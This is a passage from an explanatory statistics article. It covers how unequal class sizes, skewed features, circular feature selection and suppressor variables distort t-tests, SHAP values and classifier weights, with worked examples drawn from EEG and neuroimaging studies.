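*Same or different* (Bittmann, 2025) compared several methods in 75,000 simulations for each type of distribution, with 15 to 200 values per class. For normal data, Welch's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. Student's intervals sometimes contained it less than 90% of the time when class sizes and spreads differed.

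Welch's test becomes less reliable when one class is tiny, because it estimates that class's spread from very few values. Adusah and Brooks (2011), in *Type I Error Inflation of the Separate-Variances Welch t test*, simulated normal data with equal spreads, using 100,000 repetitions for each of 3,738 combinations of class sizes. The false positive rate of Student's test stayed between 4.5% and 5.6%, but that of Welch's test reached 7.9%, with the highest rates when the smaller class had three values. With 44 values in one class and five in the other, Welch's rate was 6.1%. The inflation was negligible once the smaller class had at least ten values.

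Neither Student's nor Welch's t-test works well if the tiny class is also the more variable one. De Winter drew five values from one distribution and two from another with four times the standard deviation. Student's test had a false positive rate of 27%. Welch's had a rate of 10% and very little power.

### Skewed features

Welch's test can also fail in larger samples if the feature is skewed. Suppose the band magnitude is usually near 1 but occasionally reaches 20. A class with ten recordings may include none of the high values. Its mean and standard deviation will then both be too low, so Welch's test divides a misleading difference in means by a standard error that is too small. Student's test is less vulnerable because it takes most of its standard deviation from the larger class.

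Curtis (2024) encountered this problem when testing whether rare genetic variants were associated with psoriasis. Welch's test produced too many false positives and some extremely low p-values when the counts followed a Poisson distribution and the groups differed in size. Student's test did much better, and a test based on logistic regression did better still.

De Winter (2025), in the data record for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, found inflated false positive rates for Welch's test under similar conditions and, unlike Tomek and colleagues, opposes making it the default. He also argues that two populations with equal means but different spreads are often implausible, and suggests comparing whole distributions instead. That makes sense for researchers who want to know whether a feature differs at all, but it is less helpful for those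 claiming specifically that its average rises during music.

For a positive, right-skewed feature such as band magnitude, it is often better to take logarithms before testing. The test then compares geometric means rather than ordinary ones. *Analyzing lognormal data* simulated 2,000 experiments for each setting and applied both Student's and Welch's tests to the logarithms. When the classes differed in both size and spread, Welch's test controlled false positives much better.

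Switching to a rank-based test doesn't solve the problem. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* cites simulations with skewed data and unequal spreads in which Welch's test had an error rate of up to 8.3%, compared with 49.1% for the Wilcoxon (Mann–Whitney) test. Many of these "errors" may have been correct detections of a difference in the distributions, but interpreting them as differences in means would be a mistake.

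A permutation test can allow for unequal spreads if it divides the difference by its estimated standard error and recalculates both after each shuffle. According to *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, Neubert and Brunner found that such a test for the ranking probability controlled false positives even in very small samples.

### How class sizes change an attribution

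SHAP compares each input with a reference set, also called background data. In a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, the value for feature j is

SHAP value = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ in the reference set)

With the same model and the same recording, a feature's SHAP value can change with the mix of classes in the reference set. Suppose alpha averages 1 during music and 0 at rest, and the model gives it a weight of 0.8. For a recording with alpha of 0.5, a reference set with equal numbers of music and rest recordings gives a SHAP value of 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. With 30 music recordings for each rest recording, the reference mean is 0.97 and the SHAP value is −0.37. With only rest recordings, the SHAP value is +0.4.

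*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) found that unbalanced clinical data could produce SHAP values far from the general trend for a variable, and recommended balancing both the reference set and the cases being explained. *A PI-Dual-STGCN Fault Diagnosis Model Based on the SHAP-LLM Joint Explanation Framework* also samples its reference set equally from each type of machine fault. But an unbalanced reference set can also be reasonable, such as when comparing a patient with a general population that is mostly healthy. Researchers should therefore report the class mix and check whether their ranking depends on it.

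Permutation importance depends on the class sizes if researchers measure it with ordinary accuracy. For example, in a test set with 900 majority cases and 100 minority cases, shuffling feature A might lower the share of minority cases that the model recognises from 60% to 10%, while shuffling feature B might lower the share of majority cases it recognises from 95% to 89%.

| Shuffled feature | Loss of accuracy | Loss of UAR |
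|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 points | 25 points |
| B | 5.4 points | 3 points |

Accuracy ranks B slightly higher, although the model can hardly recognise the minority class without A. UAR does not have this problem. In *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013) proposed the area under the curve (AUC) instead. The AUC is the ranking probability calculated for the model's scores rather than for a single feature. As *Compensation of feature selection biases accompanied with improved predictive performance* notes, it does not favour either class.

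Class weighting changes the model by making errors on the minority class count more during training. Suppose a feature reduces the average error on minority cases by 0.01, does nothing for the majority, and adds an L1 penalty of 0.002. If the minority is 10% of the data, the feature lowers the overall error by only 0.001, which is less than the penalty, so training drops it. If both classes have equal total weight, the reduction is 0.005 and the feature stays.

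In large samples, class weighting mainly changes the constant b of an unpenalised logistic regression that describes the data correctly, and the feature weights stay about the same. Attributions for the predicted probability p can still change greatly, because the effect of a small change in a feature is wⱼp(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01.

Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, studied class imbalance in British medical records, in which about 0.6% of patients had lung cancer. They trained three types of model on sets of 13,460 patients, with the share of cancer cases ranging from 50% down to 0.6%. They explained the models' predictions for the same 100 patients using SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around a single input.

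As the imbalance grew, the ten most important features differed more from those of the balanced model. At 0.6%, fewer than 10% of the features had the same rank. For one patient with cancer, the SHAP value of smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05, and the LIME coefficient of age fell from 0.15 to 0.01. Explanations changed about as much for patients without cancer as for patients with it.

Imbalance may not be the only cause. The balanced training set had 6,730 cancer cases and the most unbalanced one had 82, so the model trained on the latter had far less information about cancer. Rai and colleagues did not include a second balanced model trained on different patients, which would have shown how much the rankings vary when the class balance stays the same. Their measure also counts a feature as agreeing only if it has exactly the same rank in both models, so swapping the top two features counts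 as two disagreements.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found much greater stability on a credit dataset with 48 features. Adding artificial minority cases to the training data distorted the predicted probabilities but left the SHAP ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The result comes from a single dataset in which about 30% of cases belong to the minority class, so it is weak evidence about a class that makes up less than 1%.

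### Copying, inventing and discarding cases

Copying minority cases until the classes are equal has much the same effect on training as giving those cases more weight. In a statistical test, however, the copies count as new people. Suppose groups of 900 and 100 people differ by d = 0.1, which gives t = 0.95 and p = 0.34. Including each minority case nine times raises t to 2.12 and lowers p to 0.03 without adding any information. When there is no true difference, this copying gives a significant result about 38% of the time.

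SMOTE, the method behind the artificial credit cases, creates a new case at a random point between a minority case and one of its nearest neighbours:

new case = x + u × (neighbour − x), with u between 0 and 1

These cases aren't independent observations either, and they are often less variable than real ones. If the two original values of a feature are unrelated, a point between them has on average two thirds of their variance. A violin plot that included such cases would make the minority class look less variable than it is.

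Researchers should also set aside the test set before copying or creating cases. Otherwise, the training set may contain copies or close variants of cases in the test set. *Interpretable prediction of neonatal mortality and its key predictors using machine learning* goes further and calculates SHAP values only for models trained without synthetic cases, to avoid distorting the explanations.

Discarding majority-class cases avoids artificial data but makes the estimated difference between classes less precise. Cutting classes of 900 and 100 cases to 100 each increases the standard error by 34%. For a true difference of d = 0.3, power falls from 81% to 56%. There is no reason to discard cases before a t-test, which can handle classes of unequal size.

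The classifier and the raw-data check can use different sets of cases. In *Towards a Communication Brain Computer Interface Based on Semantic Relations* (Geuze, Farquhar and Desain, 2014), people pressed a button when a word was related to one they had in mind. The training session had 180 related and 360 unrelated words. The researchers randomly discarded unrelated trials when training the classifier so that it would not simply favour the larger class, but they did not do this for the grand averages of the responses over time.

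Researchers who discard majority cases should repeat the random draw many times. Suppose the full sample of 900 majority and 100 minority cases gives d = 0.2, with p = 0.06. Most random selections of 100 majority cases would give a d between 0.02 and 0.38, and about one in five would be significant. A researcher who reported only one selection could therefore find either a significant difference or a nonsignificant one. Retraining the model on each selection would also show how much its attributions depend on the draw.

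Repeated draws from the majority understate the total uncertainty because the 100 minority cases stay the same. A stratified bootstrap solves this by resampling each class separately, but it can't show what kinds of people are missing from a small class.

### Peaks in averages of few trials

Many EEG studies measure the highest point of an averaged response within a time window. This peak tends to be higher when the average includes fewer trials, even if the brain's response is the same. Averaging fewer trials leaves more noise, which pushes some points up and others down, and the highest point is likely to be one that the noise pushed up.

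Suppose the true response is a constant 5 microvolts over ten time points, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts in each trial. Averaging 100 trials reduces the noise to 1 microvolt, and averaging 25 trials reduces it to 2. The highest of ten independent normal values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so the results would be:

| Trials | Expected peak | Expected mean amplitude |
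|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 microvolts | 5 microvolts |
| 25 | 8.1 microvolts | 5 microvolts |

Measuring each person's peak this way and averaging over more people would make the wrong answer look more precise, but would not remove the difference of 1.5 microvolts.

*Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* applies this to the brain's response to mistakes. People make fewer mistakes when they try to be accurate, so researchers have fewer error trials to average. The larger peaks under accuracy instructions may therefore come partly from noise rather than from a stronger response to each mistake.

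The mean amplitude over a fixed window does not have this bias, because positive and negative noise cancel on average. *Brain Vital Signs* used it for this reason to compare common and rare stimuli without discarding trials. The mean from the rarer stimuli is still less precise. If researchers need the peak, they can randomly select the same number of trials from each condition and repeat the selection to see how much the result varies.

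Absolute correlations like EEGminer's have a related bias. Two unrelated signals rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a short recording, and taking the absolute value makes every chance deviation positive. With n independent time points, the average absolute correlation is about 0.8/√n, or 0.15 for 30 points and 0.07 for 120. Ludwig and colleagues used 30 seconds for both music and rest, so recording length alone would not create a difference between them. A study with longer recordings in one class would have to cut all recordings to the same length before comparing this feature.

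## Can the data that selected a feature also be used to test it?

An ordinary t-test assumes that nobody chose the feature because of how it differed between the classes in the same data. If a model or a researcher did, the test tends to confirm the choice even when the difference is noise. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Researchers can avoid it by testing on other data, or sometimes correct for it by working out how the selection changed the test.

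### Seven convincing features out of noise

The support vector machine in the EEGminer study used 3,486 correlation features. Suppose they were all independent and none of them differed between music and rest. Each p-value would then be a random number between 0 and 1. Among m such numbers, the k-th smallest is on average

expected k-th smallest p-value = k/(m + 1)

With 761 recordings in each class, this gives:

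| Rank among 3,486 features | Expected p-value | t | Observed d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 174 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

A paper that showed only the top seven features would seem to have strong evidence for all of them, and they would pass a Bonferroni correction for seven tests. Correcting for all 3,486 tests lowers the p-value threshold to 0.000014, and a feature would need an observed d of about 0.22 to pass. Readers couldn't spot the problem from the size of the differences, because the 25 hypothetical features that together could explain EEGminer's accuracy also had a d of 0.19.

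Real correlation features are not independent. This doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes them tend to occur together, so one dataset may have hardly any and another several hundred. EEGminer also ranks features by weight, not by p-value, and searches far more than 3,486 candidates. Some of its top features for music and rest had weak t-test results, which suggests that the model did not simply pick the features that differed most on their own.

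The violin plots and t-tests by Ludwig and colleagues cover "all samples, including train and test set". Including the held-out people barely reduces the problem, because in ten-fold cross-validation nine tenths of the people have already influenced the choice of features. If the best noise feature has a t of 3.63 among those people and no average difference among the rest, its expected t for everyone is 3.63 × √0.9 = 3.44, with p = 0.0006. For women and men, the features came from the fold with the highest validation accuracy, so the held-out people's data also affected which of the ten feature lists the paper showed.

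The violin plots have the same bias as the t-tests, even when they are called descriptive, because the noise that produced a small p-value also moves the two plotted distributions apart.

### Circular selection in brain imaging

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked for this error in all 134 functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. Functional MRI measures brain activity through blood flow in thousands of small cubes called voxels. At least one analysis was circular in 57 of the studies (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis, and the distortion may be small.

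The bias from reusing the data can also be very large. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues first used all the recordings to select voxels that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. Its accuracy was over 90% for both the type of object and the judgement task, compared with 50% for guessing.

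The researchers repeated the analysis with random numbers in place of the recordings, and the accuracy was about the same. The classifier had never trained on the test runs, but the voxel selection had used them. The selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to follow the conditions in the same way in odd and even runs, and this agreement raised the classifier's accuracy on the test runs. When the researchers selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding had been an artefact. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that effect was real, though the first analysis had exaggerated it.

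Strictly correcting for multiple tests during selection does not remove the bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region with a properly corrected test of A against D, then compared A with B inside it. The true difference between A and B was zero, but 20 of 100 simulations gave p < 0.05 and nine gave p < 0.01. The region they found was truly active, but noise affected which voxels at its edge were selected, and those with high values in A were more likely to be included.

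The same could happen if researchers picked electrodes where music differed from rest and then used the same recordings to test a related question, such as whether loud songs differ from quiet ones. If the first comparison had included only the loud songs, the second would be biased towards a difference.

### Choosing where to look by eye

Circular analysis doesn't require a model. In *How to get statistically significant effects in any ERP experiment*, Luck and Gaspelin (2017) used EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a stream of letters and digits. For each person, they randomly labelled 128 trials "repetitions" and 512 trials "non-repetitions", so any difference between the two had to be noise. They then looked at the grand averages, noticed two places where the curves separated, and tested the differences there.

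Both tests were significant. The supposed repetitions gave a larger response over the right side of the head between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the stimulus (p = 0.031), and at central and parietal electrodes between 150 and 250 milliseconds (p = 0.026). Luck and Gaspelin point out that they could have written a plausible paper about how quickly the brain notices a repeated letter. T-tests at every time point and electrode also produced many small p-values, but none was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Choosing a time window and electrodes by looking at the curves implicitly involves all these comparisons, but without correcting for them.

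This is a single demonstration, so it does not show how often choosing by eye leads to a false result. The false positive rates in the same paper concern a different problem, which is that an analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests several factors and all their combinations at once. With four factors, there are 15 effects. Of 10,000 simulated four-factor experiments with no real effect, 53.3% had at least one significant result. A fifth factor raised this to 79.1%, and analysing both the size and timing of the response with five factors raised it to 95.7%. These rates apply even if the researchers fix the electrodes and time windows in advance.

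Luck and Gaspelin recommend choosing the window and electrodes before seeing the data, ideally from earlier studies. Of 14 EEG papers they checked in one journal in 2015, four gave no justification for their choice or only a vague one. When earlier studies offer no guide, Luck and Gaspelin suggest averaging the conditions together, choosing the window and electrodes where this combined response is largest, and then comparing the conditions there.

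This works only if the combined average does not bias the comparison between conditions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that it can when one condition has more data than the other. Suppose researchers average 30 songs into one music curve, average that with the single rest recording, and pick the electrode with the highest result. The rest recording is much noisier than the music curve, so if noise has raised the combined average by 1 unit, it has typically raised rest by 1.94 units and music by only 0.06. Music would then appear about 1.9 units lower than rest, even if the two did not differ.

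Giving each of the 31 recordings the same weight solves this. Rest then makes up only 1/31 of the average, which exactly offsets its greater noise if the recordings are equally noisy and their noise is independent.

### When reuse is valid

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, object to the rule that researchers may use data only once. Even a t-test breaks this rule, since it uses the same values to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation. The test is still valid because its threshold accounts for the standard deviation being an estimate. They argue that any reuse can be valid if the researchers work out the distribution of the test statistic given what they have already done with the data.

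In one of their examples, researchers use the data to choose the direction of a test. They see that the first group has the higher mean and then test whether it is significantly higher. With the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645 standard errors, this gives false positives 10% of the time, because they only run the test when the difference is already in the direction being tested. Raising the threshold to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5%. Ordinary two-sided tests use this threshold, so researchers routinely make this correction without thinking of it as one.

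Kriegeskorte and colleagues disagree with Devezer and colleagues less than they seem to. They also allow reuse when the selection could not have influenced the test, for example when researchers choose electrodes by their position on the head. They accept a search through the whole brain if the correction covers every place searched. They object to ordinary p-values when the test doesn't account for the selection, and Devezer and colleagues agree that those p-values are wrong.

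A permutation test can account for the selection if it includes the model's training. The researchers shuffle the labels "music" and "rest", retrain the model from scratch, take its most important feature and calculate that feature's t-value on the same shuffled data. They repeat this many times and count how often the t-value is at least as extreme as the original one.

A thousand shuffles would require training EEGminer a thousand times, which is feasible for a model with 267 adjustable numbers. But each shuffle removes every real difference at once, so this mainly tests whether the model's best feature beats the best it would find in noise. It is a weaker test of the seventh feature on the list, which may be noise even if the first is real.

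### What accuracy on new people adds

EEGminer's accuracy was measured on held-out people, which matters because accuracy on the training data could be perfect even if the classes did not differ. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that a linear classifier with 100 features can almost always separate 100 random patterns. With 3,486 features, it could separate all 1,522 recordings of music and rest, however they were labelled.

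Noise features do not help a model classify held-out people, so if every feature in the correlation model had been noise, its UAR on music and rest would have been close to 0.5 instead of 0.68. Circular selection therefore cannot explain the whole result.

The score still cannot show which features carry the information. Suppose a model gives equal weight to ten independent features. Its UAR is 0.68 whether all ten differ between the classes by d = 0.30 or five differ by 0.59 and the other five are noise. In either case, t-tests on the training data might make all ten look convincing.

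The score can also be biased by earlier steps that used the test data. In *The Deep-Match Framework for Event-Related Potential Detection in EEG*, Żyliński, Śmigielski and Cybulski (2026) trained a neural network to detect the brain's response to a painful laser pulse, using recordings from 26 people with 16 pulses each. They chose four of the 64 channels, all in the middle of the head, because the average over all 26 people showed a clear response there. They also used the all-subject averages as templates to set the starting values of the network's first filters. They held out one person at a time for testing only after these steps.

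Each held-out person had therefore influenced both the channels and the templates. Żyliński and colleagues call the resulting risk "minimal", because an average over everyone is not tuned to any one person. This is reasonable for the channels. Each person makes up less than 4% of the average and the response to a laser pulse is strong, so leaving one person out would probably lead to the same four channels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found severe distortion in a very different situation, where the selection was from many noisy voxels.

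The templates deserve more caution because only one of the two networks used them. That network averaged an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.34 for an otherwise identical network with random starting values. (F1 combines missed responses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), and a slight advantage from exposure to the test person's data could explain part of it. Both networks may have had a further advantage, because their first stage of training, in which they learned to reconstruct EEG signals, seems to have used everyone's data.

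Żyliński and colleagues could check this quickly by recalculating the averages 26 times, each time leaving out the person they are about to test. Repeating the first stage of training 26 times would take longer but would remove the remaining doubt.

### Splitting the data and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to select features in one group of people and test them in another. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that the two sets can come from the same people if their noise is independent, but the conclusion then applies only to those people. To make a general claim about women and men, researchers have to split the data by person, as they do when testing a classifier. Otherwise, the same few women with unusually strong gamma could create an apparent class difference in both sets.

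Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose one of the 3,486 independent features really differs between music and rest, and the researchers have two valid methods. They can test every feature on all 761 people with a Bonferroni correction for 3,486 tests, or they can pick the seven features that differ most in half of the people and test those in the other half, correcting for seven tests. The table shows each method's chance of detecting the real feature, treating the two classes as separate groups.

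| True d | All features, all people | Best seven in one half, tested in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 79% |

Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest that splitting the data can increase power, because researchers then test only a few specific hypotheses. That is true of the second step here, since a feature with d = 0.2 that reaches the second half has a 53% chance of passing. However, it has only a 37% chance of ranking among the best seven in the first half, where it competes with noise features. If researchers can list all the candidates, they do better to test them all. They can't do that with EEGminer, because its range of filters is unlimited, so a split is more practical there.

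Testing only on the held-out tenth of a single fold would be much weaker. With 76 people, a feature with d = 0.2 would reach p < 0.05 23% of the time, even without a correction for multiple tests.

Cross-validation makes better use of the data because each person's data serves for both selection and testing, but never for both in the same fold. Researchers must repeat the selection from scratch in every fold, or they make the same mistake as choosing voxels using data from all the runs.

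Averaging the ten held-out differences for a feature that the model selected in all ten folds makes the analysis circular again. If the folds are of equal size, this average equals the difference in the whole sample, and a noise feature is selected in all ten folds only if that difference is large.

A valid alternative is to take each fold's top feature, even if it varies between folds, and measure its difference between the classes in the held-out people, counting the difference as positive if it is in the direction the model predicted. If the average over the folds is clearly above zero, the method finds features that also differ in new people, but this doesn't establish that any particular feature does. The usual standard error would also be somewhat unreliable, because the folds share most of their training data. To make a claim about one particular feature, researchers need to test it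 on people whose data weren't used to choose it.

### New recordings

Luck and Gaspelin consider replication the most important safeguard. To replicate a finding, researchers settle on the electrodes, frequencies and direction of the effect before recording new participants, then run one test per feature. The new sample can be smaller than the first, but it is easy to make it too small.

Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, collected all of their laboratory's studies of one EEG response to seeing symmetrical patterns. The studies had a median of 24 participants. A study of that size has 60% power to detect a response of 0.5 microvolts, which is at the low end of what they had found. An exact repetition of a successful experiment would therefore miss a real effect of this size 40% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 38 participants.

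Makin and colleagues could base these figures on 249 average responses, published and unpublished. Researchers who have selected a feature from a single dataset have only one estimate of its effect size, and selection has probably inflated it. Suppose they observe d = 0.19 and record the 435 people per class needed for 80% power. If the true effect is half as large, their power is only 29%. They should plan for a smaller effect than the one they observed.

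### Correcting the p-value for the selection

Selective inference uses all the data and corrects the p-value instead. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a selective p-value counts only datasets that would have led to the same selection.

For the best of many independent features, the calculation is short. The feature came first only because its p-value, p₁, was smaller than the second-smallest, p₂. Under the null hypothesis, a p-value that has to lie below p₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and p₂, so

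selective p-value = p₁/p₂

In the example with 3,486 noise features, the two smallest p-values, p₁ and p₂, are about 0.0003 and 0.0006. The best feature looks impressive, but its selective p-value is p₁/p₂, or 0.5. If a real difference had given p₁ = 0.000001, the selective p-value would be about 0.002. The method can be too cautious when two features have equally strong real differences, because p₁ and p₂ may both be tiny but close together, and the best feature will then not be significant. For a list of seven features, it is better to divide each p-value by the eighth-smallest.

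A neural network selects in a more complicated way. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, solve the problem for networks that analyse images, such as brain scans that may show a tumour. An attribution method marks the part of the scan that most influenced the network, the salient region. They then ask whether this region really differs from the same region in a reference scan of a healthy person:

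1. Run the attribution method on the patient's scan and mark every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.
2. Calculate z, the average brightness of the marked region in the patient's scan minus its average in the reference scan.
3. Keep everything else about the two scans fixed and vary only z. Raising z by 1 makes each pixel of the region half a unit brighter in the patient's scan and half a unit darker in the reference.
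4. Find all the values of z for which the network would have marked exactly the same region.
5. Calculate how often z would be at least as far from zero as the observed value, counting only the values from step 4.

In symbols, with 𝒵 for the set of values found in step 4,

selective p-value = P(|Z| ≥ |z_observed|, given that Z is in 𝒵)

Under the null hypothesis, Z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2σ²/k, where σ² is the noise variance of a pixel and k is the number of pixels in the region. Suppose the observed difference is 2.5 standard errors, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.012. If the network would have marked this region only for differences above 2.2 standard errors, the selective p-value is 0.0062/0.0139 = 0.45.

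Miwa and colleagues avoid running the network for infinitely many values of z in step 4 by using the fact that many common networks are piecewise linear. As z increases, each pixel's attribution score follows a straight line until some unit in the network switches on or off, and then follows another. Between two such switches, simple algebra gives the exact value of z at which a pixel's score crosses the threshold. Their software works through the intervals in turn and keeps those that produce the original region.

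For two scans without a tumour, the ordinary p-values were both 0.00, but the selective p-values were 0.43 and 0.78. For a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was still only 0.0002. In simulations with pure noise, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, while the selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. A Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives but detected the fewest real differences, because it has to allow for every region the network could have marked. An image of only 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions.

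For this guarantee, Miwa and colleagues assume that the noise is normally distributed, independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere, and that its variance is known or estimated from separate data. EEG violates the independence assumption because noise at one electrode also appears at its neighbours, so the calculation would have to include these correlations.

The test also compares one scan with one reference, not a group of patients with a group of healthy people, and it treats only the pixel noise as random. Healthy brains differ in shape and brightness, so a small selective p-value could reflect ordinary variation between people. To establish a class difference, researchers would need many people in each class and a test that accounts for the variation among them.

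The method treats the trained network as fixed and corrects only for its choice of a region in a new scan. EEGminer, however, chose its features during training, on the same recordings that Ludwig and colleagues later tested. Calculating a selective p-value for one of these features would require accounting for every dataset for which thousands of training steps end in the same filters, and nobody could do that with straight lines. A simpler model would make the correction easier. Much of the earlier work on selective inference dealt with linear models that choose features with an L1 penalty, as EEGminer does in its last step. If researchers fixed the frequency bands in advance and let only the penalty choose among them, they could adapt those methods to test the chosen features on all 761 people.

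## Why can a model rely on a feature that does not differ between classes?

A model combines its features, while a t-test or a violin plot examines one at a time. A feature with the same distribution in both classes can still improve the predictions if it cancels noise in another feature, or if the class depends on the two features in combination. A feature can also differ clearly between the classes but get no weight, because the model already has a near-copy of it.

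### Cancelling noise in another feature

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. One sensor picks up a strong heartbeat and brain activity that differs between two conditions. Another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second signal from the first leaves the brain activity, so the best linear classifier gives the two sensors equal and opposite weights. The second sensor, whose signal is the same in both conditions, is called a suppressor variable.

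Usually the noise in two features is similar but not identical. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through this case. Let the class Z be +1 for music and −1 for rest, with equal numbers of each, and let the two features be

X₁ = Z + H₁

X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with means of zero, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. The noise does not depend on the class, so X₁ averages +1 during music and −1 at rest, while X₂ has the same distribution in both.

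With X₁ alone, the best rule is to answer "music" when X₁ is above zero. The noise in X₁ has a standard deviation of √0.8 = 0.89, so the rule is right Φ(1/0.89) = 87% of the time.

To make use of X₂, a linear classifier calculates X₁ − kX₂ for some number k. Since X₂ averages zero in both classes, the two class means stay at +1 and −1 whatever k is. The variance of the noise becomes

0.8 − 2k × 0.506 + k² × 0.5

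where 0.506 is the covariance of H₁ and H₂ (0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5). This is smallest at k = 0.506/0.5 = 1.01, where it equals 0.288. Accuracy rises to Φ(1/√0.288) = 97%. Rescaling both weights by the same factor does not change any decision, and if their squares have to add up to 1, they are 0.70 and −0.71.

Suppose the noise in one music recording is −1.5 in X₁ and −1.2 in X₂. Then X₁ is −0.5, which on its own suggests rest. But X₂ is low, so the noise in X₁ was probably low too. Correcting for it gives −0.5 + 1.01 × 1.2 = 0.71, which is correctly classified as "music".

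A t-test on X₂ should find no difference between the classes, because its null hypothesis is exactly true. More recordings would not help, and neither would a test sensitive to the whole distribution. The model still benefits from X₂, which cuts its error rate from 13% to 3%.

The connection between X₂ and the class appears only when researchers take X₁ into account. In a scatter plot of the two features, the classes form two tilted clouds side by side. Among recordings with X₁ close to zero, X₂ averages −0.63 during music and +0.63 at rest, a gap of about three standard deviations. The partial correlation summarises this in one number. It is the correlation between X₂ and the class after removing what X₁ predicts about each:

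partial r = (r₂z − r₁₂r₁z) / √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁z²))

r₂z and r₁z are the correlations of X₂ and X₁ with the class, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two features. In the example, r₂z = 0, r₁z = 0.745 and r₁₂ = 0.533, so the partial correlation is −0.70.

### Suppressors outside the textbook

The "noise" can be anything that affects a feature without being related to the class. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose follows

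G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. If glucose is 130 after a small breakfast (C = 25), the probability of diabetes is 99%. After a large one (C = 100), it is below 0.1%, because the breakfast explains the high reading.

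A good model therefore treats a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and the Shapley values for C reflect this. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that carbohydrates protect against the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in which a disease marker has a different normal level in women and men. A model needs to know the patient's sex to interpret the marker, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

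In EEG, a suppressor can be the signal from an earlier moment in the same recording. Haufe and colleagues point out in the 2013 paper that a classifier may give a large weight to the signal before a stimulus just to subtract it as a baseline. Someone who reads the weights as a map of brain activity might think the brain anticipated the stimulus.

EEGminer could have used this kind of baseline too. People differ in how strong their EEG is overall, and the model has no resting value from the same person to subtract. If music raises alpha but does not change theta, theta at the same electrode indicates how strong that person's signals generally are. The model would then give theta a negative weight even though theta does not differ between music and rest.

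### How large a suppressor's weight can be

Ignoring features with small weights does not reliably remove suppressors. In one example from Wilming and colleagues, the suppressor's weight is 0.90 and the informative feature's is 0.42. The suppressor's weight is larger partly because of the features' units, since the suppressor varies much less. After standardisation, its weight is a little over half that of the informative feature, as in the worked example (−0.50 and 0.94). With one informative feature and one suppressor of this kind, the suppressor's standardised weight is always smaller.

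This no longer holds when several features share the signal. Suppose ten electrodes record the same brain activity and the same heartbeat, each with its own noise of equal strength, and an eleventh, the suppressor, records only the heartbeat. The best classifier averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh, so the weights are 0.1 for each of the ten and −1 for the suppressor. If activity, heartbeat and noise all have a variance of 1, the standardised weights are 0.17 and −1. The suppressor therefore ranks first by weight magnitude, although it is the only electrode that does not differ between classes.

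Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, found that classifiers seldom gave high weights to features that did not differ between classes in more realistic data. They took resting recordings from electrodes implanted in one epilepsy patient, divided them into two invented conditions, and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in one condition. They then checked whether two kinds of linear classifier gave high weights to channels without the signal. Some of these channels ranked too high when the signal was weak, but they rarely reached the top ten, and the problem disappeared when the signal was strong.

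This is reassuring for strong effects, but EEGminer's accuracy on music and rest suggests that the effects there are weak. The researchers also did not vary the correlation of noise between channels, which determines how useful a suppressor is. The formula for k does not include signal strength. Stronger signals probably helped because the classifiers could already separate the conditions and had little to gain from cancelling noise.

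### Two features that matter only together

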